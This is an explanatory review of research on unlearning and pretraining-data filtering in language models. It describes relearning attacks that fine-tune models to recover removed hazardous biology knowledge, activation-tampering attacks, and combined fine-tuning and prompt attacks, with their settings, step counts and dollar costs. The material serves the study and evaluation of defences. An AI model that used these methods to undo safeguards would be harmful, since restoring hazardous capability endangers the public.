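Most unlearning methods change a model's outputs to try to make it behave like a model that never saw the forget set. Lee and colleagues tested what happens when this succeeds almost perfectly. They trained the original model to copy the control, which they call the oracle, and named the experiment oracle matching.

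The copying uses distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each possible next token. The training error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL = sum over tokens of p × ln(p ÷ q).

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree exactly. If the teacher gives two tokens 50% each and the student gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.02. If the student gives them 99% and 1%, it is 1.61.

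Lee and colleagues distilled the control into two students, one starting from the original model's weights and one from random weights. They trained both on English and Korean text, or on all four kinds of arithmetic problem mixed with English. The divergence fell to nearly zero for both students. They then attacked the two students and the control.

The student that started from the original model relearned Korean, multiplication and division much faster than the control. The student that started from random weights relearned at about the control's speed. The gap appeared on the worst-case curve and at each learning rate.

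Before the attack, all three models gave almost the same answers to ordinary text in both languages, so a tester could not have predicted from those answers alone which one would relearn quickly. The difference must have been in the weights, and Deeb and Roger also define removal in terms of the weights.

The student that started from random weights helps rule out other explanations for faster relearning. It had also read Korean text, but it was trained to match the predictions of a control that knew no Korean, so the text taught it little. It had processed more text than the control, so extra training alone does not speed up relearning. The remaining explanation is the Korean that the original model learned in pretraining.

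This result is harder to dismiss than the failure of another unlearning method. In practice, nobody has trained the control model that a method tries to imitate, so one could always blame the method's failure on a poor approximation. Here the approximation was nearly exact, and the knowledge was still easy to recover. However, the divergence was not exactly zero, and the researchers measured it on text like the training data, so a jailbreak might still have revealed a difference between the models. Neither limitation gives developers a reason to rely on ordinary benchmark scores.

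In a later personal essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee argues more broadly that a network does not store its abilities in separate pieces. Removing one therefore means rebuilding the structure that supports it, which takes more compute the more has to change. He suspects that no method that uses little compute will ever achieve robust removal, but says he has no formal argument for this. The experiments support a weaker claim, that training on outputs alone was not enough for robust removal in two small models. They did not include more selective methods such as CIR and MCU, which did better in their developers' own tests.

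### Unlearning first, then distilling

Since a randomly initialized student distilled from the control resisted relearning, Lee and colleagues replaced the control with a teacher that a developer could have in practice, the original model after ordinary unlearning. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on the forget set. For each method, they tried eight learning rates and chose the one that best balanced forgetting the target knowledge with keeping the rest.

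Before any attack, the unlearning looked very effective. MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, and the loss on English only from 4.94 to 4.99. A model that gave the same probability to all of Gemma's 256,000 tokens would have a loss of ln(256,000), or 12.45, so the unlearned model was barely better than uniform guessing on Korean. This unlearning required labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. The attack then quickly restored the unlearned skills.

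They then distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialized student of the same size, using the original pretraining data without labels and as many training steps as the original model. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases their curves came close to the control's.

The weakest result was RMU on arithmetic. The RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems, and its accuracy on addition and subtraction had fallen to 62%. The MaxEnt teacher scored 1.3% and 80%, respectively. Lee and colleagues think a student can rebuild a skill if its teacher has not suppressed that skill well enough.

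A teacher can also leak knowledge while it answers harmless questions. An online post, also titled *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, gives the example of a company with data centres in two cities, one of them secret. On a harmless sentence about the public site, a teacher that knows about both will also give the secret city a high probability, and the student will learn it. The researchers saw signs of this when they unlearned a small model's ability to tell stories about trees and then distilled the model. An attack still brought the ability back in the student, which they say would not have happened if they had filtered the stories out of the training data. This leak was probably rare in the main experiment because English and Korean share so little context, but hazardous and ordinary biology share much more.

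In the post's comments, Fabien Roger, co-author of the held-out-facts test, questioned whether unlearning before distillation differs much from filtering. He suspects that an RMU model produces noise when it detects harmful text and otherwise behaves as before, so it acts as a filter during distillation. A developer could instead train a classifier on the same few labels. The researchers replied that small differences in the unlearned model's outputs on harmless text might matter, though they had not tested this. If Roger is right, the students' resistance is further evidence for filtering and weaker evidence about unlearning.

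### Damaging the weights only partly

Distilling into random weights takes about as much computing as pretraining. UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs) is a cheaper version in which the student starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

student θ = (1 − α) × θ + α × β × N.

θ stands for the unlearned model's weights and N for random weights of the kind used to start a new model. α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains noise at 6% of the usual starting size. The student then learns from the unlearned model until it recovers at least 95% of that model's performance on the retain set, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once.

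Lee and colleagues measured the result on a scale between the unlearned model and the control:

robustness = (P(UNDO) − P(unlearned)) ÷ (P(control) − P(unlearned)).

P is each model's performance on the forget set after the attack. If the attack brings the unlearned model to 80%, the control to 50% and the UNDO model to 65%, robustness is −15 ÷ −30 = 50%, although the attacker still ends up with 65% accuracy. A robustness of 100% means only that the model is as hard to attack as the control. On arithmetic, the control's accuracy after the worst-case attack is about 50%, according to the researchers' post.

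The experiments used values of α from 0.1 to 0.8 and were repeated with five seeds. More damage gave more robustness but took more compute to repair. On the language task the relationship was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. On arithmetic, a meaningful improvement required α of at least 0.55. The size of the noise mattered much less than α.

At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computing that retraining would take. Reaching 50% robustness took about 30%. Both figures exclude the computing used to train the original model. Roger called the results underwhelming, because he had hoped for near-perfect removal with about 1% of the computing used for pretraining. The researchers answered that developers may have faster ways to distil and often distil their models anyway, so the extra computing could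 be small. Distillation in their experiments was also surprisingly slow, taking about as much computing as retraining. They suggested that they had trained the original models too briefly, which would understate how much computing retraining normally takes. If so, the percentages could be lower for a fully trained model, but these experiments don't show whether they would be.

The claim that UNDO needs fewer labels is easier to defend. Filtering requires labels for the whole pretraining corpus, while UNDO requires them for about 0.01% of it.

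On both synthetic tasks, UNDO also kept more of its resistance than the other methods after 40 steps and after 500. Two of those methods, RepNoise and SAM (sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the loss), lost much of their protection in the longer attack. Lee and colleagues tried eight settings for each, so the comparison did not depend on one poor choice of settings.

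### WMDP without a control

To test a more realistic model, Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion weights and was trained by Google on 2 trillion tokens. They first used MaxEnt or RMU to unlearn hazardous knowledge of biology or cybersecurity. They then shrank every weight by a quarter without adding noise (α = 0.25, β = 0) and distilled on 300 million tokens of web text, encyclopedia articles and instructions.

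This time the attacks varied in more than the learning rate. Some trained on a mixture of WMDP's hazardous and harmless papers, and others on questions and answers a language model had written from those papers. The researchers also varied the length of the passages, and in some attacks they shrank and perturbed the weights slightly before fine-tuning. They list eight attacks, though the text counts seven, and they ran each at several learning rates. They tried every attack on UNDO, to avoid choosing only attacks that suited the older methods, and reported the most effective one for each method. RepNoise was much more vulnerable to the attacks that perturbed the weights first.

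Averaged over four seeds, UNDO slowed relearning for both subjects and both unlearning methods, but it also lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average. On general ability and resistance to relearning together, UNDO did about as well as the other methods on this model, although it had clearly beaten them on the synthetic tasks.

More damage would probably have made the model more resistant, but they could not repair it:

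| α | MMLU accuracy after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At α = 0.6, the setting that worked well on the small models, Gemma-2-2B did no better than guessing. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short distillation. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of Gemma's pretraining data, whereas the small models needed about 20% or 35% of theirs to recover from the same damage. For Gemma, 20% would be 400 billion tokens, more than 1,300 times what they used. The explanation is plausible, but the WMDP experiment does not test it.

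The experiment also lacks a control model, since nobody has trained Gemma-2-2B without hazardous biology. It can show that the UNDO model relearns more slowly than the unlearned model did, but it can't provide the robustness percentage used in the smaller experiments.

### How close to the control is close enough

Lee and colleagues describe some curves as closely approximating the control's, but they set no threshold for calling the knowledge removed. Two curves can agree even when the knowledge remains, because both models score poorly at the start after good unlearning and both have learned the subject after a long enough attack. Hidden knowledge shows up mainly between these points, so a comparison at step 0 or after very many steps is weak evidence of removal. A single number, such as the area under the curve, is also weak evidence if it gives too much weight to the start and end.

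One way to judge a gap is to compare it with the differences among controls. For example, in *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and measured how much biology text an attacker needs to bring the loss on biology back to a baseline level. One control left out only the articles that a classifier had marked as biology. A stricter one also left out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science.

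| Model | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Control without biology | 85 million |
| Control without biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

SGTM (Selective Gradient Masking) steers biology knowledge into a small set of weights during pretraining and deletes those weights afterwards. The two controls differ by about 8%, so a gap of that size between a treated model and a control means little. The RMU model relearned with about a seventh as much text, a difference too large for the choice of control to explain.

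The control must also match the treated model in general ability, since a damaged model may relearn slowly only because it learns everything slowly. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem with a control for TOFU, a Llama model with about one billion weights that learned only the authors in the retain set. The researchers attacked the control and the unlearned models with a mixture of forget-set and retain-set data. They then measured extraction strength, which is higher when a model needs less of an answer to complete the rest.

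| Model | Extraction strength before attack | After attack | General ability after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.597 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.742 | 0.601 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.331 | 0.600 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning | 0.055 | 0.104 | 0.463 |

The control barely improved, although the attack data included the forgotten authors, so nearly all of RMU's recovery came from knowledge the model had kept. Forget-Retain Pruning, the researchers' own method, deletes weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. Its score after the attack is the closest to the control's, but the model had lost more than a fifth of its general ability compared with the control, and part of its resistance may come from that loss. The same doubt applies, to a lesser degree, to UNDO, whose students may stop at 95% of their teacher's performance.

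Even if a model's relearning curve matched the control's perfectly, the curves would measure only average loss. A model could relearn Korean as slowly as the control and still retain one Korean document, because a single document hardly changes the loss on 500,000 tokens. To test whether a model retains a dangerous fact, a tester would still need held-out questions about it.

Removal also looks cleaner in the synthetic tasks than it would with a real corpus. Half of the language model's training data was Korean, and the researchers knew exactly which half. A hazardous subject takes up a small part of a real corpus, and no filter finds all of it. In another experiment, on English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues found that a filtered model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly once the filter missed even a few of the stories. A control model for a real subject may therefore have learned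 some of it, and a treated model could match that control while retaining some of the knowledge.

Most real models have no control. Chen and colleagues had one for TOFU, but when they tested Qwen2.5-14B on WMDP, they could compare the unlearned versions only with the original model. Other researchers have trained models with 6.9 billion weights on filtered data, so they can compare unlearned models with a control on hazardous biology itself.

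## Ten thousand steps against models trained on filtered data

Most unlearning tests on WMDP lack a control model that has never read about hazardous biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several such models with 6.9 billion weights to test whether filtering the training data makes an open-weight model hard to teach afterwards. They attacked the models for 10,000 steps, twenty times as many as Lee and colleagues used. Since the filtered models have little hidden knowledge to recover, the attack mostly measures how fast a model can learn the subject from scratch.

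### Training without the subject

The researchers, mainly from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained each model on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were English web text. The last 50 billion were half web text and half a mix of academic papers, instructions and encyclopedia articles. The researchers repeated a little of the data for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

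The filter looks for 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from WMDP's hazardous biology papers. The strong version discards every document with two or more of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of those in the final mixture. The weak version does the same with the web text, but in the final mixture a small classifier rechecks the flagged documents, which lowered the share removed to 4.96%. In one test on labelled documents, the term list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The strong filter therefore also removes a good deal of harmless biology.

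For comparison, the researchers applied two post-training defences to the unfiltered model: Circuit Breakers, which had the best unlearning score in the tests by Che and colleagues, and Circuit Breakers with latent adversarial training, which simulates attacks on activations as in RMU+LAT. They left out TAR because it takes a lot of compute to train and damages the model.

They also used two stricter versions of the WMDP biology test, because always picking the longest option scores 46% on the full set. One drops the 405 questions that three other language models all answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868. The other has 1,076 questions and scores each option separately, so the model cannot compare them. Guessing scores about 25% on both.

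| Model before any attack | MMLU (general knowledge) | 868 questions without shortcuts | 1,076 questions, options scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.9% | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Weak filter | 44.8% | 34.0% | 26.8% |
| Strong filter | 43.2% | 35.4% | 24.4% |

Filtering lowered the scores by 8 to 12 percentage points, so an attack only has to raise them by that much for a filtered model to match the unfiltered one. The gap is small because the unfiltered model knows little biology. The researchers stopped training it once it passed 50% on the full WMDP set. It scores 52.8% on that set, compared with 72.4% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Sampling error on 1,076 questions is about 1.3 points, more than a tenth of the largest gap.

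### The attack in full

The attack trains on the 24,453 hazardous biology papers in WMDP's forget set, cut into about 80,000 excerpts of up to 2,048 tokens. With a batch size of 16 and two epochs, the number of steps is

80,000 × 2 ÷ 16 = 10,000.

The run processes 305 million tokens, or about 30,000 per step. A batch holds at most 16 × 2,048 = 32,768 tokens, which is also the maximum for the entire one-step attack by Che and colleagues. The 305 million tokens are still only about 0.055% of the number processed in pretraining.

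Every run used a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵. Two runs updated all the weights and two used LoRA, and the published curves show the mean and standard deviation of the four. Mixing WikiText into the attack data did not help.

This is a long attack with few variations. O'Brien and colleagues say they did their best to tune their attacks, but they list one learning rate for both full fine-tuning and LoRA, while Che and colleagues used rates 2.5 to 5 times as high for LoRA. If the rate was too low for LoRA, those runs pull down the average, and an attacker would use full fine-tuning instead. O'Brien and colleagues mention no warm-up, though in a side experiment on models that had also trained on deliberately false biology, they found that a warm-up steadied the attack and made it slightly more successful. The attack also trains on papers, although Deeb and Roger recovered more with questions and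 answers. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks would probably recover more.

### Scores along the curve

The filtered models resisted fine-tuning better than either post-training defence on both sets of questions. The researchers say the filtered models resisted all 10,000 steps and outperformed the post-training defences by more than an order of magnitude. They published the relearning curves as plots, without tabulating the values or the step at which each model reaches a given score.

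That makes it unclear what "resist" means. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe the same experiment as showing that recovering the lost performance takes up to 10,000 steps. Readers might conclude from this description that the safeguard is gone by 10,000 steps, but from *Deep Ignorance* that it lasts at least that long. A stated threshold, such as the number of steps a filtered model needs to reach the unfiltered model's original 36.3%, would remove the ambiguity.

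The difference between filtering and unlearning is clearer when the attack data is harmless. When the researchers repeated the attack with WikiText in place of the biology papers, Circuit Breakers quickly stopped working, with or without latent adversarial training, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Separately, they fine-tuned the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on 98,764 ordinary four-choice questions, about 36 million tokens. On the 868 questions without shortcuts, the unfiltered model rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the weakly filtered one from 33.9% to 35.8%. Practice with the format helped both by about two points and did not narrow the gap.

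One tampering attack changes the model's activations and leaves its weights alone. The researchers searched for a single perturbation, applied at five layers, that makes the model answer 32 practice questions correctly. On four-choice questions, the attack worked surprisingly well on the filtered models, and Circuit Breakers with latent adversarial training held up better. When each option was scored separately, filtering held up better. The researchers suspect that the perturbation brings out general tricks for answering four-choice questions. Such tricks would have to work even with the 405 easiest questions removed, but they would explain why the gain disappears when the model cannot compare the options. Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack.

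### Steps, examples and tokens

O'Brien and colleagues compare their budget with those of earlier attacks that tried to elicit knowledge of hazardous biology. For each study, they list the largest number of unique examples, the largest batch and the longest run, even if these come from different experiments. The table below gives seven of their eleven rows, including an attack by Łucki and colleagues on unlearned models. The last column multiplies steps by batch size to give the number of examples processed, counting repeats.

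| Attack | Unique examples | Batch size | Steps | Steps × batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

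The longest and shortest attacks differ by a factor of 1,250 in steps and 5,000 in examples processed. The ranking also depends on the unit, since Łucki and colleagues ran six times as many steps as Tamirisa and colleagues but processed about a twentieth as many examples. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* ran for twenty times as many steps as the one by Tamirisa and colleagues, but it processed 2.5 times as many examples and only 1.5 times as many unique ones.

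The units give different results because they measure different resources. With AdamW at a fixed learning rate, the number of steps limits how far the weights can move, and batch size has little effect. Steps are therefore a sensible unit when the knowledge is already in the model and the attack only has to undo its suppression. The number of unique examples measures how much new information the attacker supplies, which matters more for a filtered model that has to learn the subject. Ten passes over the same 1,000 excerpts give a model less to learn from than one pass over 10,000. The number of tokens processed determines how much compute the attack uses, since longer texts and larger batches make each update take more compute.

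Examples also vary in length. Those in *Deep Ignorance* average about 1,900 tokens, so its 160,000 examples contain 305 million tokens. The same number of 512-token excerpts would contain at most 82 million. The table leaves out example length, learning rate and number of attempts, which can matter as much as the columns it includes.

Some entries also depend on which experiment or version the compiler picked. The row for Che and colleagues omits their 50-step runs, and the row for Tamirisa and colleagues omits two 5,000-step attacks from the original version of their paper. At the smallest batch size Tamirisa and colleagues used, 32, each of those attacks would have processed 160,000 examples, as many as the attack in *Deep Ignorance*. At their usual batch size of 64, each would have processed twice as many. *Deep Ignorance* therefore has the largest budget in steps, but whether it has the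 largest in examples processed depends on which version of Tamirisa and colleagues' paper is used.

### From steps to dollars

The price of the attack follows from the cost of pretraining. Training one of these models took about 15,632 hours on H100 chips, Nvidia's standard processors for this work, for 550 billion tokens. That is about 35 million tokens per chip-hour. At the same speed, the attack needs

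305 million ÷ 35 million ≈ 8.7 chip-hours.

Maiwald and colleagues get nearly the same figure from the running time. O'Brien and colleagues say that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, and Maiwald and colleagues take this as the total for all four runs. That makes 34 chip-hours, or 8.5 per run. They allow 10 chip-hours for a run that updates every weight, which costs $50 at $5 per chip-hour. If each run had taken 17 hours, it would have cost $170, but the pretraining speed suggests that the 17 hours covered all four runs.

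The table gives the cost of attacks of different lengths on the same model, calculated from the pretraining speed, a price of $5 an hour and 30,500 tokens per step.

| Steps | Tokens | Time on one chip | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,500 | 3 seconds | less than 1 cent |
| 500 | 15 million | 26 minutes | $2 |
| 10,000 | 305 million | 8.7 hours | $43 |
| 100,000 | 3 billion | 3.6 days | $430 |

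A small setup would probably run somewhat slower than a large training cluster, and the attacker would also pay for failed attempts. Trying ten learning rates with five seeds each takes 50 runs, which would cost about $2,200 in total at 10,000 steps per run. That is still far less than the original training, which would cost about $78,000 per model at the same rates.

The 10,000 steps cost $43, which agrees with the tens of dollars that Casper and colleagues estimate in their review. They also suggest that an attack takes minutes, which is optimistic for this model. A 10,000-step run takes more than four hours on two chips and would need dozens of chips to finish in minutes, though an attacker working in private can wait four hours.

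### What a tenfold increase is worth

Casper and O'Brien led both the review and *Deep Ignorance*, so they are judging their own result. They concede in *Deep Ignorance* that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. They argue that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) repeat this judgement in the conference version.

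A tenfold or even twentyfold increase in cost is a weak financial barrier. It raises the price of an attack from $2 to $43, and the extra $41 would not stop someone willing to spend weeks trying to misuse a model.

The stronger argument for filtering is that attack data may be expensive. O'Brien and colleagues point out that WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and suggest that good attack data might require tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. That estimate may be too high for the kind of attack they ran, because the $200,000 also paid for writing questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and the papers in the forget set came from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research. But data on genuinely dangerous methods would be harder to find and check. The researchers say that nobody understands well how the effort spent on a dataset affects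 the success of training on it.

Training on harmless text from WikiText is enough to undo Circuit Breakers, so an attacker who knows nothing about biology can do it with a free dataset. A filtered model does not recover this way. The attacker has to supply the missing knowledge, and someone with no expertise cannot easily tell which papers contain it. This advantage depends on the kind of data the attack requires, which a step count does not measure, and it would remain even if the filtered model needed only 1,000 steps.

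The protection filtering gives also depends on what else an attacker can download. With no attack, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 46.3% when the options are scored separately, ten points above the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance*. Filtering one model therefore does little to limit access to knowledge that comparable models contain.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

The attack budget covers only training, not information the user puts in the prompt. To test the effect of such information, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial language model, write 1,000 four-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set. They asked the questions with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt.

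The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to find an answer in a passage. Filtered models that were also trained with Circuit Breakers mostly failed even with the answer in the prompt, because that method disrupts the processing of hazardous text whatever its source.

The researchers then combined the attacks, first fine-tuning the models and then giving them the abstract. No defence they tested withstood this. Each defence covers a different weakness, and Circuit Breakers, which stops the model from using the abstract, is undone by fine-tuning. The effect of filtering remains, but the prompt now supplies the information that was filtered out.

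O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can search for the right passage could read it without the model, which would limit how much the model helps. Casper and colleagues' review treats this as unsettled. Human experts search better than novices, and the same may be true of models, so a model that knows no virology might also be worse at finding and combining sources. To their knowledge, nobody has tested this directly on large models.

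Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two 1.7-billion-weight models from another group, one of which had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. After 1,218 steps of fine-tuning on harmful requests and answers, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the other. Answering a rude or dangerous request takes no specialised facts, so the model has little to learn from the fine-tuning. Filtering does not always work for knowledge either. Casper and colleagues cite a test by Wallace and colleagues in which filtering proved ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and suggest that the result may depend on how developers implement the filter.

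### Filtered models under attack in 2026

Later experiments measured how much money and how many tokens it took to recover other filtered models. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models of between 8 million and 3 billion weights, which learn from amino acid sequences rather than text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of some of these models. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed proteins and counted a model as recovered once it matched an unfiltered model of the same size on a given test.

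The largest model needed between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of arithmetic operations) to recover its ability to predict missing parts of viral proteins. At $4 per H100-hour, that is $47 to $79. The range is wide because the researchers scored this model at only four points during the attack. Larger models took more compute to recover, only partly because they use more compute per token. The model with 650 million weights is about four times the size of the one with 150 million, but it took at least nine times as much compute to recover. The study has the threshold that *Deep Ignorance* lacks, and the dollar figures from the two are about the same.

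In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make filtered models harder to teach. They trained language models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights, using medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject, and discarded the fifth of the training text that a classifier rated most medical. Their method, also called DETER, adds one step of gradient ascent on some of the discarded documents every 50 training steps. They then fine-tuned each model on biomedical papers from PubMed and counted the tokens it needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model did. They chose the best learning rate and schedule for the attacker in each case and averaged over three seeds.

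| PubMed tokens needed | 113 million weights | 521 million weights | 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 130,000 | 120,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 170,000 | 160,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering single tokens | 160,000 | 180,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering with DETER | 390,000 | 1.58 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest size, DETER multiplied the number of tokens needed by about 20. Applying RMU to a model already trained on filtered data increased that number by less than half. DETER's largest model lost some ability in biology, the subject nearest to medicine, but less than the models treated with RMU or token filtering.

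The absolute numbers in *DETER* are far smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*. A filtered model caught up after about 100,000 tokens, which is three or four steps of the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, and the 2.09 million tokens for DETER amount to fewer than 70 steps. The main reason is probably that the two papers measure recovery differently. *DETER* measures how well a model predicts medical text, and a model can improve at that quickly by picking up the vocabulary and style of medical papers. *Deep Ignorance* tests whether a model can answer questions about the content, which takes facts. The models in *DETER* are also much smaller, and Glarou and Jaggi searched for the attacker's best settings, while O'Brien and colleagues report only one learning rate.

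In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest models until it had used 0.08% as many tokens as pretraining, far past the point at which the models predicted PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model. The DETER models still scored lower on medical questions than models trained with filtering alone, but by the end they scored about the same as models trained with token filtering. DETER's ninefold advantage over token filtering in predicting text did not carry over to the questions.

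## Ranking unlearning methods with one fixed attack

Many comparisons of unlearning methods run one attack, with one learning rate, on every model, whereas Glarou and Jaggi looked for the attacker's best settings on each model. Xiao and colleagues (2026) used a single fixed attack, as did Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, which gives reasons for doing so.

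TRIAGE mainly measures how unlearning changes a model's weights. For each weight, the researchers compute the average squared gradient over a set of texts. A large value means that a small change to the weight strongly affects how well the model predicts those texts. With F as the list of these values, the shift caused by unlearning is

shift = ‖F before − F after‖ ÷ ‖F before‖ × 100%,

where ‖·‖ is the length of the list treated as a vector. They measure the shift on the forget set, on harmless text from the same field and on WikiText. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU shifted the values by 7.1% on the forget set, 6.0% on the neighbouring text and 0.2% on WikiText. Gradient ascent shifted them by 4.2%, 6.9% and 15.3%, so it changed the model most on text that it should have left alone.

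The researchers used the relearning attack to test whether this shift is related to how much knowledge comes back. They applied 12 unlearning methods to each of four models and attacked the results of 11 of them, or 44 models in total.

### The attack and the case for it

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Attack data | 50 documents from the forget set |
| Epochs | 5 |
| Batch size | 4 |
| Optimizer and learning rate | AdamW, 1×10⁻⁵ |
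| Schedule | Warm-up over the first 3% of steps, then a straight-line decay |
| Weights trained | LoRA at rank 16, on the same layers that unlearning changed |
| Maximum length | 500 steps |

The number of steps is 50 × 5 ÷ 4 = 62.5. In practice this is 60 steps if the training code drops the incomplete batch at the end of each epoch, or 65 if it keeps it. The limit of 500 steps has no effect, because it only matters with more than 400 documents. The warm-up lasts about two steps. If the attack cuts documents at 512 tokens, as the biosecurity unlearning did, the 50 documents contain at most 25,600 tokens.

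This attack is small but well suited to the models. Most of the unlearning methods also used LoRA at rank 16, so they changed each weight matrix by a matrix of rank 16 at most. A second rank-16 change to the same layers can in principle cancel the first exactly. The attack might do worse against a method that changed every weight.

Ataee and Triantafillou argue that a relearning attack should use little compute, so that recovery reflects how easily the knowledge returns rather than how much compute the attacker used. Giving every model the same budget makes the results comparable. They accept that a stronger attack would recover more from every model, and they claim only to rank the methods at this budget, not to measure absolute robustness.

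Using the same attack settings for every model prevents testers from tuning the attack harder against a rival's method than against their own. It also makes the test easy to repeat and avoids the upward bias that comes from picking the best of many noisy scores. However, even if a stronger attack would recover more from every model, that doesn't imply the ranking would stay the same, because the stronger attack may help more against some methods than others.

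### What the attack ranked

The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP's biosecurity questions, ordered by how much accuracy rose. The original model scored 69.8% on these questions and 65.7% on general knowledge, which here means the MMLU subjects unrelated to biology or computer security.

| Method | General knowledge before attack | Biosecurity before attack | Biosecurity after attack | Rise in points |
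|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-RMU | 61.4% | 26.9% | 68.7% | 41.8 |
| RMU | 64.7% | 32.9% | 69.4% | 36.5 |
| SimNPO | 60.8% | 50.2% | 69.7% | 19.5 |
| NPO | 62.9% | 52.9% | 69.4% | 16.5 |
| DPO | 64.1% | 64.1% | 69.8% | 5.7 |
| Gradient difference | 24.0% | 24.7% | 27.2% | 2.5 |
| Obliviate | 65.9% | 70.0% | 70.7% | 0.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.8% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 0.0 |

Adaptive-RMU is a variant of RMU, and SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the model to prefer a refusal over the real answer.

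The attack brought the first five models back to the original model's level. They all finish between 68.7% and 69.8%, and the sampling error on 1,273 questions is about 1.3 points. DPO looks about seven times as resistant as Adaptive-RMU when measured by the rise in accuracy, but its accuracy rose least because it had unlearned least. Ranking the five by rise in accuracy exactly reverses their ranking by accuracy before the attack.

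The same holds for the average over biosecurity and cybersecurity, which is the score that Ataee and Triantafillou use to compare methods. For each of the eight methods that left Llama-3.1-8B's general ability mostly intact, the rise during the attack is within one point of the accuracy that unlearning had taken away:

| Method | Average accuracy lost in unlearning | Average accuracy regained in the attack |
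|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-RMU | 30.8 points | 30.2 points |
| RMU | 27.6 points | 27.4 points |
| SimNPO | 18.3 points | 17.3 points |
| NPO | 16.8 points | 15.9 points |
| DPO | 5.3 points | 5.9 points |

(The other three lost and regained less than one point.)

On this model, accuracy before the attack predicts recovery almost perfectly, which weakens one of their conclusions. They found that the shift on the forget set correlates with recovery (r = 0.76 across these eight methods) and suggest that the shift therefore carries information that accuracy before the attack does not. The correlation may exist only because methods that lower the WMDP score more also change the weights more.

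An attack can separate methods only if it leaves them at different scores. If it is too weak, every model stays near 25%, and if it is strong enough to restore everything, every model returns to its original score. In the second case, the methods might still differ in how fast they recover, which a score every five steps would show but a single score after 60 steps does not. The final scores are a little more informative on two of the other models, where NPO finished 3.6 points below the original Zephyr-7B and SimNPO finished 3.3 points below the original Llama-3.2-3B. These gaps are small compared with the differences in how much the attack raised scores.

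Low recovery can also have causes unrelated to resistance. Gradient ascent and gradient difference left Llama-3.1-8B scoring around chance on general questions as well as hazardous ones, which Ataee and Triantafillou rightly treat as collapse. They report an exception on Zephyr-7B, where the attack raised the hazardous score of the gradient-ascent model by 16.5 points and its general accuracy from 26.3% to 54.5%, so the fine-tuning had partly repaired a broken model. On Qwen3-32B, most methods had not lowered the WMDP score, so there was nothing to recover. The researchers list only one set of unlearning settings per method, and settings that worked on a model with seven billion weights may have been too weak for one with 32 billion. RMU, for instance, brought Zephyr-7B down to 27.4% on biosecurity but left Qwen3-32B at 83.0%, slightly above where it started.

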